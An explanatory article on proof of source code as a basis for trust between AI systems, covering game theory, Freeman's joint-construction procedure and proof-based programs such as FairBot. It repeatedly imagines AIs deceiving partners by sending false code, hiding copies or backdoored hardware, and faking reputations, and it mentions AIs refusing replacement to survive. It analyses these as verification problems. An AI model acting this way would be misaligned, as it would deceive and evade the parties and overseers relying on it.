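# Proving source code as a basis for trust between AI systems, and the limits of the idea

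## Why would one AI need proof before trusting another?

Proving source code is a proposed way for artificial intelligence (AI) systems with different goals to trust each other. Contributors to SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent machines, and LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, developed the idea in 2008 and 2009. According to the proposal, an AI could prove to another party which program it runs, for instance by letting that party watch the construction of its replacement. The other party could then work out the AI's goals from the program and predict its actions, which would let the two keep agreements that neither would risk based only on the other's promise.

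Source code means the full specification of how a system makes decisions. For a neural network, that is its weights (the numbers set by training) and the program that runs them. A proof of source code is evidence that convinces another party that a system runs a stated program and will keep running it.

The proposal grew out of an economic problem. In *trade or merge?*, a message to SL4, Wei Dai (2008) listed the costs two corporations face when they trade: bargaining, enforcing contracts, and missing opportunities because each knows things the other does not. He argued that two AIs would face the same costs when they trade. Proof of source code is relevant mainly to the cost of enforcement.

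### What a promise is worth in the prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists usually illustrate the problem with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players, A and B, each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is A's payoff, and the second is B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

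The payoffs are values of each player's utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the player prefers. They already include everything the player cares about, so kindness or a dislike of cheating can't be added as a further reason for A to cooperate. If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same holds for B, so both defect and get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each by cooperating. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) uses the same game, with a highest payoff of 4, and a related game which shows that even two agents with almost identical interests can undercut each other down to the worst level of service.

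If the players can talk first, A can promise to cooperate, but the promise doesn't change the payoffs in the table. B defects if it doesn't believe the promise, and has even more to gain by defecting if it does, because it would then get 5. B also learns little about A from the promise, because a player who intends to defect has every reason to say the same thing.

A lacks a commitment, meaning a restriction on one's own future actions that one cannot later undo. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as credible when others believe that the one who made it will follow through. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) gives two ways to make a commitment credible: bind the agent to a fixed strategy, or penalise it for breaking its word. Unlike talk alone, either method changes the game.

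A cleverer promise is conditional. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, had considered the last round of a repeated dilemma against a "paperclipper", an imagined AI that values nothing but paperclips. He wrote that he would cooperate if and only if he expected the paperclipper to cooperate if he did and defect if he didn't. If both players really work this way, the outcomes 5, 0 and 0, 5 cannot occur, so each in effect chooses between 3 and 1. Dai (2009), in *Newcomb's Problem vs. One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, pointed out that the paperclipper would like Yudkowsky to believe that it meets the condition while it in fact defects, so Yudkowsky has to spend resources on finding out. If finding out uses up more than either player would gain from cooperation, which is 2 each with the payoffs above, there is no cooperation.

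Each AI must also verify the other, and both must know that both checks have happened. Suppose A has verified B's program, but B does not know this. B then has no reason to expect A to cooperate, and if B cooperates only when it expects cooperation, it will defect. The two need common knowledge, meaning that both know a fact, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

### How much trust a deal requires

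In a simpler case, only one side takes a risk. An AI can enter a deal that is worth 3 to it if its partner keeps the bargain and 0 if the partner cheats, or it can stay out and get 1. If p is the probability that the partner keeps the bargain, entering yields 3p on average, so it is better than staying out only if p exceeds one third.

The prisoner's dilemma has no such threshold. If B cooperates with probability p whatever A does, A gets 3p by cooperating and 1 + 4p by defecting, so A does better by defecting even if B is certain to cooperate. In the simple deal, A has no temptation to cheat and only has to decide whether to rely on someone else. *Trust and Cooperation* (Kuipers, 2022) uses "trust" in a similar sense, to mean a willingness to make oneself vulnerable because one expects good intentions or behaviour from another.

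The threshold is as low as one third only because being cheated does the AI so little harm in this example. If being cheated left it with −10 instead of 0, p would have to exceed 11/13, or about 85 per cent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) likewise treats trust as a private threshold that the delegator sets for each context, so an agent with an excellent public record may still fall short when the stakes are high.

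The same arithmetic shows how much a proof is worth. Suppose the AI can use a perfect test to learn in advance whether its partner will deal fairly. It enters if the partner will and stays out otherwise, for an average payoff of 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Without the test, it averages the larger of 1 and 3p. The test therefore adds at most two thirds of a unit, when p is one third. It adds little when the AI already trusts the partner or when honest partners are very rare. So a proof that takes a lot of resources makes sense only for large deals, which was also Dai's view in 2009.

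### Why human safeguards may not carry over

People often cooperate without being able to read each other's minds. The simplest explanation is that they meet again. Suppose both players follow the grim trigger rule, which is to cooperate until the other defects and then defect forever. Let γ be the weight of each round relative to the one before it, which can be read as the chance of another round. Cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − γ). Betrayal brings 5 at once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + γ/(1 − γ). With these payoffs, cooperation holds if γ is at least one half.

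The threat of future punishment fails to sustain cooperation if the relationship is likely to end soon, and it doesn't help with a choice that comes only once. Conitzer and Oesterheld remark that a nuclear war is fought only once. They also report experiments on a model of players in a social network, where small changes in the parameters moved the whole population from full cooperation to none. With AIs, it may also be unclear who is meeting again. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, note that people can copy, branch and fine-tune an agent, so it may have no unique future continuation. If the agent gives no weight to how others treat its continuations, the threat of future punishment gives it no reason to cooperate.

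Reputation extends the principle to strangers. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes it as a valuable asset that its owner can put up as collateral for good behaviour in a passing encounter. This works only if the owner cannot abandon a bad reputation and start again under a new name. Suppose that others cooperate with newcomers, and that taking a new identity reduces an agent's payoff by k. An agent that cheats every partner and then changes its name earns 5 − k a round, against 3 for honesty, so it does better by cheating whenever k is less than 2. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this choice more fully. In its model, a cheat loses the future business that its good name would have brought and must also pay to re-establish itself, but both losses shrink if it can rebuild quickly. A good name also attracts more business, which gives the agent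 more to steal at once.

New identities are easy to create in software. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) argues that there is no dependable way to tell one agent from thousands of structurally identical ones, so swarms of clones can evade reputation systems. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined real-world registries built to ERC-8004, a proposed standard for recording the identity and reputation of AI agents on a blockchain. Most of the registered identities were placeholders with no working agent behind them, and fake identities were being used to manipulate reputation scores on all three blockchains studied.

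Even a real record from a single, persistent agent can mislead. In the comments on Dai's 2009 post, a user named saturn imagined an opponent whose past one-shot dilemmas had ended in mutual defection 87 per cent of the time, mutual cooperation 12 per cent, and a mismatch 1 per cent. Saturn's point was that such a player evidently matches whatever its partner does, so one should cooperate with it. Dai replied that he could not tell why it had cooperated. It might really decide that way, or it might only want others to think so, and the difference would show in the first game whose outcome stayed secret. An AI that can plan over long periods could presumably keep up such an act for as long as it was useful. If an AI can rewrite itself, its record could mislead even if it had never been acting, because the record may come from a program that no longer runs.

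Current AI systems respond to reputation. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) finds that models track it and reciprocate without special training, and that this tendency seems stronger in models with more reasoning ability. *CoopEval* (2026), which tested language-model agents in several social dilemmas, found that reputation was significantly less effective at supporting cooperation than repeated play with the same partner. In the opening round, before anyone had a history, most models other than the Gemini models free-rode on a common fund or undercut their partner 50 to 100 per cent of the time. These experiments measure how today's models tend to behave, and don't show that a model is committed to behaving that way.

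Courts, unlike reputation, can impose a penalty that does not depend on future business. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that agents could connect to existing mechanisms such as escrow payments and legal contracts. This seems sensible for an agent that acts for an identifiable company. But *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which recommends named arbitrators and cancellation periods, concedes that these can unwind a bad agreement only at human speed. If an agent has no accountable owner, a court has nobody to fine. A court also has to be stronger than the parties before it. Dai raised the extreme case in 2008, asking who will act as the trusted third party once only two great powers remain.

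An older way to earn trust is to give a hostage. A ruler who left a son at a rival's court gave the rival a reason to believe him. The nearest equivalent in agent markets is a stake, a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats. In the prisoner's dilemma above, cheating a cooperative partner earns 2 more than honesty, so a forfeit larger than 2 makes cheating unprofitable. Gatta and colleagues find that a stake strengthens the case for honesty but also makes honest business more expensive. Somebody must hold the deposit, so a third party is needed again. The deposit must also be something the agent would miss, and an AI that can copy itself loses very little by handing over a copy.

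People find it hard to suppress a blush or a catch in the voice, so these signals carry some information about their intent. An AI can produce whatever outward signals serve its purpose, just as it can with any other output. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* reports that non-verbal social signals already influence whether models cooperate. If anything, this makes the models easier to deceive, because a partner can easily display warmth whatever its intent.

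An AI may meet a copy of itself, which gives it a ground for trust that people lack. If it cooperates, the copy very probably will too, and mutual cooperation beats mutual defection. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether this is a good reason to cooperate. It is one under evidential decision theory, because cooperating is a sign that the copy will cooperate, but not under causal decision theory, because one player's choice does not cause the other's. Both sides assume that the opponent really is a copy, but an AI that wanted to exploit its partner would also claim to have the same source code.

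### Transparent goals and predictable actions

The proposal offers transparent goals and predictable actions, which are easy to confuse. An AI's goals are transparent if another party can reliably read them from the system or be given a proof of them. Its actions are predictable if another party can foresee them well enough to rely on them, whether or not it knows the goals behind them.

A paperclipper is known to want as many paperclips as possible, but a less capable partner cannot predict what it will do next. Similarly, a club player knows that a strong chess program is trying to win but cannot predict its next move. Knowing the paperclipper's goal does not make it a safe partner. It will keep a bargain for exactly as long as doing so yields more paperclips than every alternative it can find, and the partner cannot list those alternatives.

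A fixed lookup table, which pairs each possible input with an output, has predictable actions but no clear goal. Anyone with a copy can find the row for the current situation and see whether the system will pay for the goods, but a great many utility functions would fit the same rows. This hardly matters for a single deal, because the p in the one-third threshold is the probability of an action, and p is 1 if the relevant row reads "pay". However, a table that covers every combination of just twenty yes-or-no observations needs more than a million rows, and no table of feasible length covers everything that might happen in a long partnership.

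An agent's goals matter in situations nobody foresaw. Perrault and Wilder compare two agents that both cooperate with copies of themselves, one because it cares about its group for its own sake, the other because the copies happen to share its aims. The two behave alike while those aims coincide, so a partner that had only watched their past behaviour could not tell them apart. If a copy's interests come to conflict with the agent's own, the first agent should keep cooperating and the second should stop.

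## How could an AI prove which program it runs?

An AI that wants its partner's trust could send the partner a file containing its source code, but the file alone doesn't prove that the sender runs that program. A paperclipper could write the program of an honest trader, send that, and keep running its own. The partner needs to know what is running on the sender's hardware now, and what will be running there when the sender has to keep the bargain.

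Which program a machine runs is a physical fact, so an observer can in principle discover it by inspecting the machine. In a 2023 discussion on LessWrong, one participant suggested connecting a debugger or an oscilloscope to the AI's processor, copying out its memory, working out the program from the copy, and then proving whatever the observer cares about. The participant admitted that this is hardly realistic for the hardware that runs current AI systems. An AI might help by compressing itself to fit on one isolated processor, and a partner could refuse to deal with an AI that would not do this. Another participant asked what the compact version would prove about the full-sized one. It would presumably prove nothing if the full-sized AI still exists somewhere.

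Another suggestion was to let the partner audit the AI's logs at any time and compare them with the declared program and the AI's visible actions. Logs can show that a machine runs a certain program, but not that it runs nothing else. Suppose the machine can do 100 units of work a second and the declared program needs 60. The partner could demand that the machine use the other 40 on puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check, which would leave no capacity for a secret program. But this works only if the partner knows that the machine's capacity is 100 and that the program needs 60. An AI that had found a way to run the program in 30 units would secretly have 30 to spare. The puzzles would also leave an honest AI with no spare capacity if it had to defend itself.

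### Freeman's proposal

Tim Freeman, a contributor to SL4, proposed a method that avoids inspecting an existing machine. He was already interested in how a powerful AI should treat others. The blogger Peter (2007) wrote in *AI Motivated by Compassion and Respect* that a paper of Freeman's clarified many of the problems humans must solve to coexist with a superhuman AI, but Freeman (2007) acknowledged in *Compassion vs Respect; Exponential discounting of utility* that the paper had not yet made sense to anyone he hadn't explained it to in person.

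Suppose A wants to prove to B that it runs program S. Freeman's procedure goes as follows:

1. A agrees to let a new machine, A′, take its place, and A and B together monitor the building of A′.
2. While the work goes on, both of them check that A′ will run S.
3. When A′ is complete, A gives it everything A owns and shuts down.

B never learns which program A was running, but it doesn't need to, because after the handover A no longer exists and S controls A's former resources. This holds even if A was a paperclipper or a liar. B has watched A′ since its first component, so none of A′'s history is hidden from B. The procedure also commits A in a way that a promise would not, because A cannot take back its resources once it has shut down. If both AIs want proof, B goes through the same procedure and B′ replaces it.

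Dai had remarked in 2008 that checking a new AI during its construction seems much easier than verifying what an existing AI runs. In 2009 he took up Freeman's procedure on LessWrong, where Yudkowsky had suggested studying how AIs would behave if they had common knowledge of each other's source code. The procedure was a way for them to get that knowledge. Dai coined the term "secure joint construction" for the technology, in which two parties build a machine together while each checks that it runs the agreed program. The same technology would allow two AIs to merge by handing their resources to one jointly built machine.

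Another LessWrong user asked Dai for something more rigorous, ideally two small programs that could play in a tournament. Dai answered with a simplified model in which each player sends a string of text to a trustworthy construction service. The service builds one machine for each distinct string and uses the string as that machine's program. Each player then decides whether to hand its resources to the machine. If it does, the machine makes that player's moves from then on. Dai expected the players to submit the same program and hand over everything. The program would cooperate if every player had done so and defect otherwise. The model doesn't show how two suspicious AIs could get a trustworthy construction service.

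A cannot force the proof on B, because B has to help monitor the work. If A could force it, A might first rewrite itself to accept only a lopsided bargain and then prove that it had, leaving B to take the bargain or get nothing. One participant in the 2009 discussions objected that this tactic works only on a partner that follows causal decision theory, and so treats A's program as fixed and chooses its best response to it. Under Freeman's procedure, B can also simply refuse to attend.

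### What the two sides have to watch

While A and B assemble A′, each must make sure that every part does what it appears to do and nothing more. A processor might contain a second program that stays dormant until it is time to keep the bargain, or a power supply might hide a radio through which a surviving copy of A could send orders. B has a reason to cheat too, because a part that gave B control of A′ would also give it everything A had owned. Neither side can therefore safely let the other supply the parts.

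Random inspection would help. Suppose A supplies 100 processors, B chooses 99 to take apart, and the remaining one goes into A′. If A has tampered with one processor, that processor has a one in a hundred chance of ending up in A′. If A has tampered with two or more, B is certain to open at least one of them. This assumes that B can recognise tampering, and the method uses up 99 processors to build one machine.

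Checking the program is harder than comparing two texts. A compiler translates source code, which programmers can read, into the machine code that the processor executes. The computer scientist Ken Thompson pointed out in 1984 that a compiler can insert hidden instructions into the programs it translates. It can also insert this behavior into new versions of itself, so the behavior persists even though no source code contains any trace of it. A and B could therefore both read S line by line and still build a machine that does something else.

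*Perhaps it is more important to trust the people*, an essay on trust in software, describes the defence that David Wheeler published in 2009. An investigator uses the suspect compiler and a second, independent one to translate the suspect compiler's source code. The two resulting compilers should behave identically, even if their machine code differs. Each new compiler then translates the same source code again, and the two results should match bit for bit. A mismatch suggests that one of the original compilers added something. The method suits joint construction because A and B can each bring a compiler, and they are unlikely to plant the same trick by accident. If S is a neural network, they can also compare its weights with the agreed copy number by number, though they still have to trust the program that loads the weights and reports them.

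The handover is probably the weakest point. B can watch one machine stop and count the resources that reach A′, but it can't check every place where A might have left a copy or see what resources A has kept back. Joint monitoring therefore makes B much surer of what A′ is but does little to establish what else exists. The auditors in the 2023 discussion had the same difficulty with their logs, because seeing one program run doesn't rule out another.

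How much this matters depends on the deal. If A′ has to pay B for a shipment, and B has seen the full price arrive in an account that only A′ controls, a hidden copy of A can't stop the payment. If the deal is a promise never to attack, B has to know that A has handed over every weapon and every means of making more, because a single concealed factory might undo the deal. The procedure therefore works best when the resources that could be used to break the deal are easy to identify and count.

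A may also have power that it doesn't hold directly. One commenter on Dai's proposal observed that each side would need to trust every entity that owes allegiance to the other. If A has subordinate AIs, or allies who would act for it, shutting A down doesn't remove them. The same commenter also mentioned resources that A cannot divide, such as privileges that outsiders have granted it. These would have to pass to A′ automatically, and whether they do depends on how the outsiders wrote the terms.

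### Who goes first?

When both AIs replace themselves, one has to shut down first. If A goes first and its replacement, A′, is programmed to always cooperate, B can cancel its own replacement and exploit A′. The commenter who raised this problem saw no way to guarantee that either both replacements happen or neither does.

Dai replied that A and B can choose a program that makes handing over safe. He used the case of a single joint machine that receives the resources of both. If only A hands over, the machine acts exactly as A would have acted. If only B hands over, it acts exactly as B would have. It carries out the cooperative plan only if it has received the resources of both. With the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, A's first and B's second, the results are these:

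| | B hands over | B keeps its resources |
|---|---|---|
| **A hands over** | The machine controls both sets of resources and carries out the cooperative plan: 3, 3 | The machine controls A's resources and acts as A would, so it defects, as does B: 1, 1 |
| **A keeps its resources** | The machine controls B's resources and acts as B would, so it defects, as does A: 1, 1 | The machine controls nothing, and A and B both defect: 1, 1 |

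A gets 3 for handing over its resources if B does the same, and 1 if B doesn't. If A holds back, it gets 1 either way. So neither A nor B can lose by handing over, whichever goes first, because the program is conditional. If they had programmed the machine to cooperate with whatever resources it received, A would get 0 and B would get 5 when only A handed over, which is the prisoner's dilemma again.

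The table leaves out whatever an AI loses by making the transfer. Suppose that loss is c for each AI, and A thinks B will hand over with probability q. A then expects 1 + 2q − c from handing over and 1 from holding back, so it should hand over only if q is greater than c/2. If c is 0.5, A has to think B is more than 25 per cent likely to hand over. Two AIs that each expect the other to hold back will both hold back, even though both would gain from the exchange. Talking first can help them more than it would in the original dilemma, because an AI that expects its partner to hand over now wants to do the same.

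Dai's solution also assumes that the machine can detect whether each side has handed over all its resources. If B transfers nine tenths of its resources and hides the rest, and the machine counts this as a full transfer, the machine will start to cooperate while B still has the means to cheat. Dai's program removes the risk that comes from the order of the transfers, but it doesn't reveal hidden copies or withheld assets.

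The commenter who raised the objection thought that two separate replacements could work as well as one joint machine. A′ would have the same values and decision rules as A, but would also carry out its side of the contract only if B has made the change too. A then risks nothing by going first, because A′ behaves just as A would have until B follows.

With separate machines, however, A′ and B′ must each learn that the other is ready, and a cheat could interfere with their messages. Suppose A′ sends its confirmation and B′ receives it and begins to cooperate, but a hidden copy of A cuts the line before B′'s reply arrives. A′ then treats B′ as a defector and exploits it. Adding another confirmation wouldn't help, because the cheat could cut off that one instead.

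Dai proposed a protocol for a similar problem, in which two programs have to agree that both are cooperators. They take turns sending each other a 1 or a 0 over an encrypted line, choosing largely at random. Neither may send more than one 1 beyond the number it has received. If a program receives some large number N of 1s before a deadline, it treats the other as a cooperator. Otherwise, it treats the other as a defector. To cheat, someone must cut the line in the short interval after one program has received its Nth 1 and before the other has. An outsider who can block the messages but not read them has to guess when to do this. According to Dai, the chance of guessing correctly falls towards zero as N grows. He offered the protocol as a proof of concept, and thought that a joint machine probably avoided the problem.

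Another suggestion was to transfer the resources visibly and in small portions to limit each side's risk. If each AI divides its resources into 100 equal parts and waits for the other to send one before sending its next, a cheat can gain an advantage of only one part. The commenter who had asked who goes first agreed that gradual transfer might be useful but didn't think it solved the problem, because the AIs would still risk losing a portion to treachery unless they had a safe way to send it, in which case they could send everything that way at once.

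### Cost, distance and willingness to be replaced

The same commenter warned that replacement would take a lot of resources at best, that distance might make it impossible, and that minds other than machines might not want it. Dai accepted these points and said he had assumed that the necessary technology exists.

The procedure requires a new machine, inspections and time from both AIs. One participant in the 2023 discussion thought it might be more efficient to change the payoffs, as governments do when they exchange hostages, than to spend time and energy on proofs and verification protocols. Only a large bargain is likely to justify the procedure, unless the AIs can use the same replacement for many later deals. The commenter's version allows such reuse because it gives A′ a general ability to make binding agreements.

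Distance is a problem because B has to observe the construction. If A is on Earth and B is near the closest star, a question and its answer take more than eight years. B could send a representative, but it would have to trust that representative and rely on A not to tamper with it on arrival. B could also watch through cameras, but it would then have to trust the cameras and whoever maintains them. Two AIs in different data centres face similar difficulties on a smaller scale, because each can send the other any signal it chooses. Cryptographic proofs and signed statements from chips are attempts to remove the need for an observer on site.

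Whether an AI will accept this procedure depends on what it values. An AI that cares only about an outcome, such as the number of paperclips in the world, loses nothing by shutting down if A′ will achieve that outcome at least as well. One that values its own survival may see the procedure as its death, even if A′ faithfully pursues its other goals. Dai compared the joint machine to a robot that two people program together and leave all their property to when they die. Few people would accept those terms to secure a contract. An AI that refuses the procedure might be planning to cheat, or it might only want to survive.

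### Building on neutral ground

In the 2023 discussion, one participant argued that neither side should host the construction. If B inspects a system that A controls, A has a strong incentive to deceive B and controls everything B sees. A also has to worry that B will use the visit to spy. The participant proposed that the two AIs build a third machine in a neutral place, where both could observe it closely and neither would control it. The machine would act for both of them, according to the compromise they had negotiated. Each would have little opportunity to cheat and would risk little beyond revealing some of the technology needed for the work.

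The participant who had started from the problem of deception replied that this was the same problem in another form, because each AI still has to trust that the new machine is what it seems. Either AI could also secretly build another machine elsewhere to work against the agreement, or break a promise to shut down. The advocate of neutral ground answered that the original AIs wouldn't need to shut down, because the joint machine would have both sides' cooperation and would outcompete them. The critic replied that an AI might do better by striking while the others were putting their resources into the joint project. That objection seems sound as long as the original AIs keep enough power to strike, so a neutral site doesn't remove the need for a full handover.

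Someone also has to prepare a neutral site. *Perhaps it is more important to trust the people* cites the sociologist Susan Shapiro, who observed in 1987 that audits, licences and guarantees move trust to the guardians who operate them, who then need guardians of their own. *Believable Promises* considers a shared computing platform on which a monitoring program reassembles each new AI before it may join. A newcomer that wasn't there when the others built the platform has to consider that the platform may be a trap.

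The article proposes evidence that would have been very hard to fake at the time. People at several sites would film themselves starting the platform from published source code and distribute the films so widely that nobody could later find and alter every copy. Newcomers could then inspect randomly chosen computers on the platform to check that they run the published code. If one computer in a hundred ran something else, a check of 300 would miss all of the altered ones only about 5 per cent of the time. According to *Believable Promises*, the evidence is sufficient if the newcomer still values the promise highly after allowing for the remaining doubt.

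This is also the best answer to the complaint that neutral ground only moves the trust problem. Moving the problem is worthwhile if cheating is easier to detect in the new place. The advocate of neutral ground suggested adding the chance of detection to the payoffs. Let d be the probability that the other side discovers cheating in time to call off the deal. Cheating yields 1 if discovered in time and 5 if not, an average of 5 − 4d, while honesty yields 3. Honesty is therefore the better choice if d is more than one half. If inspection at A's own site would catch one in five attempts to cheat and inspection at a neutral site would catch four in five, moving to the neutral site is enough to make honesty the better choice.

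Another participant made a similar point about airport security. Checkpoint designers only have to make smuggling difficult enough that it isn't worth attempting, which doesn't require outsmarting every smuggler. The critic answered that a traveller knows roughly how the airport will search and that the penalty for being caught is jail, whereas an AI cannot know what a rival will do and may be eliminated if it misjudges one. Higher stakes make the standard much stricter. If the payoff for undetected cheating were 101 instead of 5, the probability of detection would have to exceed 98 per cent for honesty to have the higher expected payoff, and an AI would need to be very sure of its inspectors to believe they were that good.

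## What can AIs agree on once each knows the other's code?

Suppose A and B have both completed a proof of source code and have common knowledge of each other's programs. The payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma are still 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects. But A's program can now take B's program as an input, so A's action can depend on how B's program works.

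In what game theorists call a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Every program receives the text of the others, and its output is that player's action. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) defined a program equilibrium as a set of programs such that no player gains by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. He started from John von Neumann's observation in the 1940s that a computer program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In his example, two programmers use a shared computer, and each decides whether to open some private disk space to the public. The computer guarantees that the programs they submit are the ones that run. Between two AIs, a proof of source code would have to provide that guarantee.

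### A program that cooperates only with its copy

Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other player's program has exactly the same text, and otherwise defects. If A and B both submit it, they both cooperate and each gets 3. If B submits anything else, A's program defects, so B gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. Neither player can gain by switching programs, so the two copies are in equilibrium. They cooperate even though they play only once, without reputation or outside enforcement.

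Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, because neither player can get more than 1 by changing its program alone. Reading code therefore makes stable cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

The idea is older than Tennenholtz's paper. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a 2026 podcast interview, Oesterheld, a researcher on cooperation between AIs, told Filan that it dates from about 1984 and that later papers reinvented it perhaps three times. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) credits the exact-copy program to the economist Preston McAfee and the game theorist J. V. Howard, who both published it in the 1980s. The game theorist Ken Binmore considered players who exchange their programs before a game, but still thought it irrational to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

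### What the folk theorem allows

Tennenholtz also proved a general result, called a folk theorem, about which bargains programs can sustain. Game theorists had long known similar theorems for repeated games. Suppose the players could produce a set of payoffs by each choosing an action, possibly at random. Some program equilibrium yields those payoffs if every player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it. In a two-player game, this minimum is the player's security level, the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other does.

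The proof uses a longer version of the exact-copy program. All players submit the same text, which lists each player's agreed action and the actions the others will take to punish that player for deviating. When the program runs, it looks up which player it is acting for and compares the other players' texts with its own. If they all match, it takes that player's agreed action. If one differs, it carries out the punishment for the player who submitted it, so that player gets no more than its minimum.

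In the prisoner's dilemma, each player's security level is 1, because a player who defects gets either 1 or 5. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, so it qualifies. Many lopsided bargains qualify too. If A always cooperates and B cooperates 60 per cent of the time, A averages 1.8 and B averages 3.8. If B cooperates only one time in three, A averages exactly 1 and B about 4.3. Even then, A can't do better by submitting another program, because B's program would defect and A would get at most 1. The theorem shows that any of these bargains would hold once both players had submitted the programs for it, but it doesn't determine which one they would choose.

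### Why exact matching is brittle

The exact-copy program compares texts, so it defects if the other program has even one extra space. Oesterheld gave Filan the example of one programmer who writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another who writes "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". The two rules mean the same thing, but the programs defect against each other. Even the original inventors' programs would have failed to cooperate with each other. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues note in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that Howard wrote his in the programming language BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula in the mathematical theory of computation.

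Barasz and colleagues use the name CliqueBot for a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, and compare a world of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to anticipate every suitable partner and check that each would cooperate in return.

Brittleness matters less if the AIs replace themselves using Freeman's procedure, because they can agree on the program's text before they build anything. They can share one text even if they have different goals, since Tennenholtz's longer program contains separate instructions for each player. But if two AIs from different developers prove what code they already run, their programs will almost certainly differ. Each then needs a program that responds to what the other program does, regardless of how it is written.

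If A runs B's program to see whether it cooperates, and B's program starts by running A's, which starts by running B's again, neither ever produces an answer. Researchers have found that programs can avoid this regress either by proving what the other will do without running it or by adding a little randomness to the simulation.

### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

Vladimir Slepnev posted a puzzle about such proofs on LessWrong in 2010. Two programs have access to their own and each other's source code. Each searches all proofs up to some enormous length for one that shows both programs will give the same output. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Slepnev, writing as Cousin it, argued in *AI cooperation in practice* that the two programs cooperate, even if they use different proof systems and length limits.

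Barasz and colleagues developed the idea with a simpler program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers strong enough to describe how computer programs run. If the axioms prove only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only after proving that its opponent does too.

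When two FairBots meet, they cooperate, as shown by a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. This result is harder to see because each program needs a proof that the other will cooperate, so one might expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect.

Let □φ mean that a proof of the statement φ exists. Löb's theorem says that if the axioms prove "□φ implies φ", they also prove φ. In other words, if a system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, it can prove the statement itself. Let *a* be the statement that A's FairBot cooperates with B's, and *b* the statement that B's cooperates with A's. The argument has five steps:

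1. A's code shows that □*b* implies *a*, because A's program cooperates if it finds a proof of *b*. B's code likewise shows that □*a* implies *b*.
2. So if *a* and *b* both have proofs, both are true.
3. A proof of "*a* and *b*" provides a proof of each.
4. So a proof of "*a* and *b*" would make "*a* and *b*" true, and the axioms can prove this.
5. By Löb's theorem, the axioms therefore prove "*a* and *b*".

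Each program finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and so cooperates.

The theorem's proof is short enough to follow in this case. It uses a sentence, Ψ, that refers to itself: "If this sentence has a proof, both programs will cooperate." Suppose Ψ has a proof. A machine can check a proof, so there is also a proof that Ψ has a proof. Together, these two proofs give a proof that both programs cooperate. The programs find it and cooperate. So if Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate, which is what Ψ states. This argument is therefore a proof of Ψ, and since Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate.

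A similar argument doesn't show that they defect, because FairBot acts only on proofs of cooperation. A proof that its opponent will defect has no special effect on it.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) divides the case for equilibrium into two questions, whether two FairBots cooperate and whether either player could gain by submitting a different program. Löb's theorem shows that they cooperate. If B instead submits a program that defects against A's FairBot, no proof that B cooperates can exist, so A defects and B gets 1 instead of 3.

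Barasz and colleagues show that FairBots cooperate with each other even if they are written in different programming languages, and in some cases even if their proof systems contradict each other. A FairBot needs to predict only one action by its opponent, so it can cooperate without information about its opponent's goals. A paperclipper and an honest trader could therefore cooperate, as long as both ran programs of this kind.

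### Telling a conditional cooperator from an unconditional one

FairBot cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, so it gets 3 when it could safely have taken 5. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw and propose another program, PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against a program that always defects.

When PrudentBot looks for the second proof, it uses an extra axiom, that the axioms of Peano arithmetic don't contradict each other. FairBot defects against a constant defector only if it never finds a proof that the defector cooperates. Contradictory axioms would prove every statement, including that the defector cooperates, so a proof that FairBot defects has to assume that there is no contradiction. Kurt Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove this about itself if it is true.

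In the table, each cell gives the payoff to the program on the left when it meets the program at the top.

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | Exact-copy | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Always defects** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Exact-copy** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

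PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against every program here. The unconditional cooperator gets nothing from three of the five programs, so an AI that would cooperate with anyone has good reason not to prove this to a PrudentBot.

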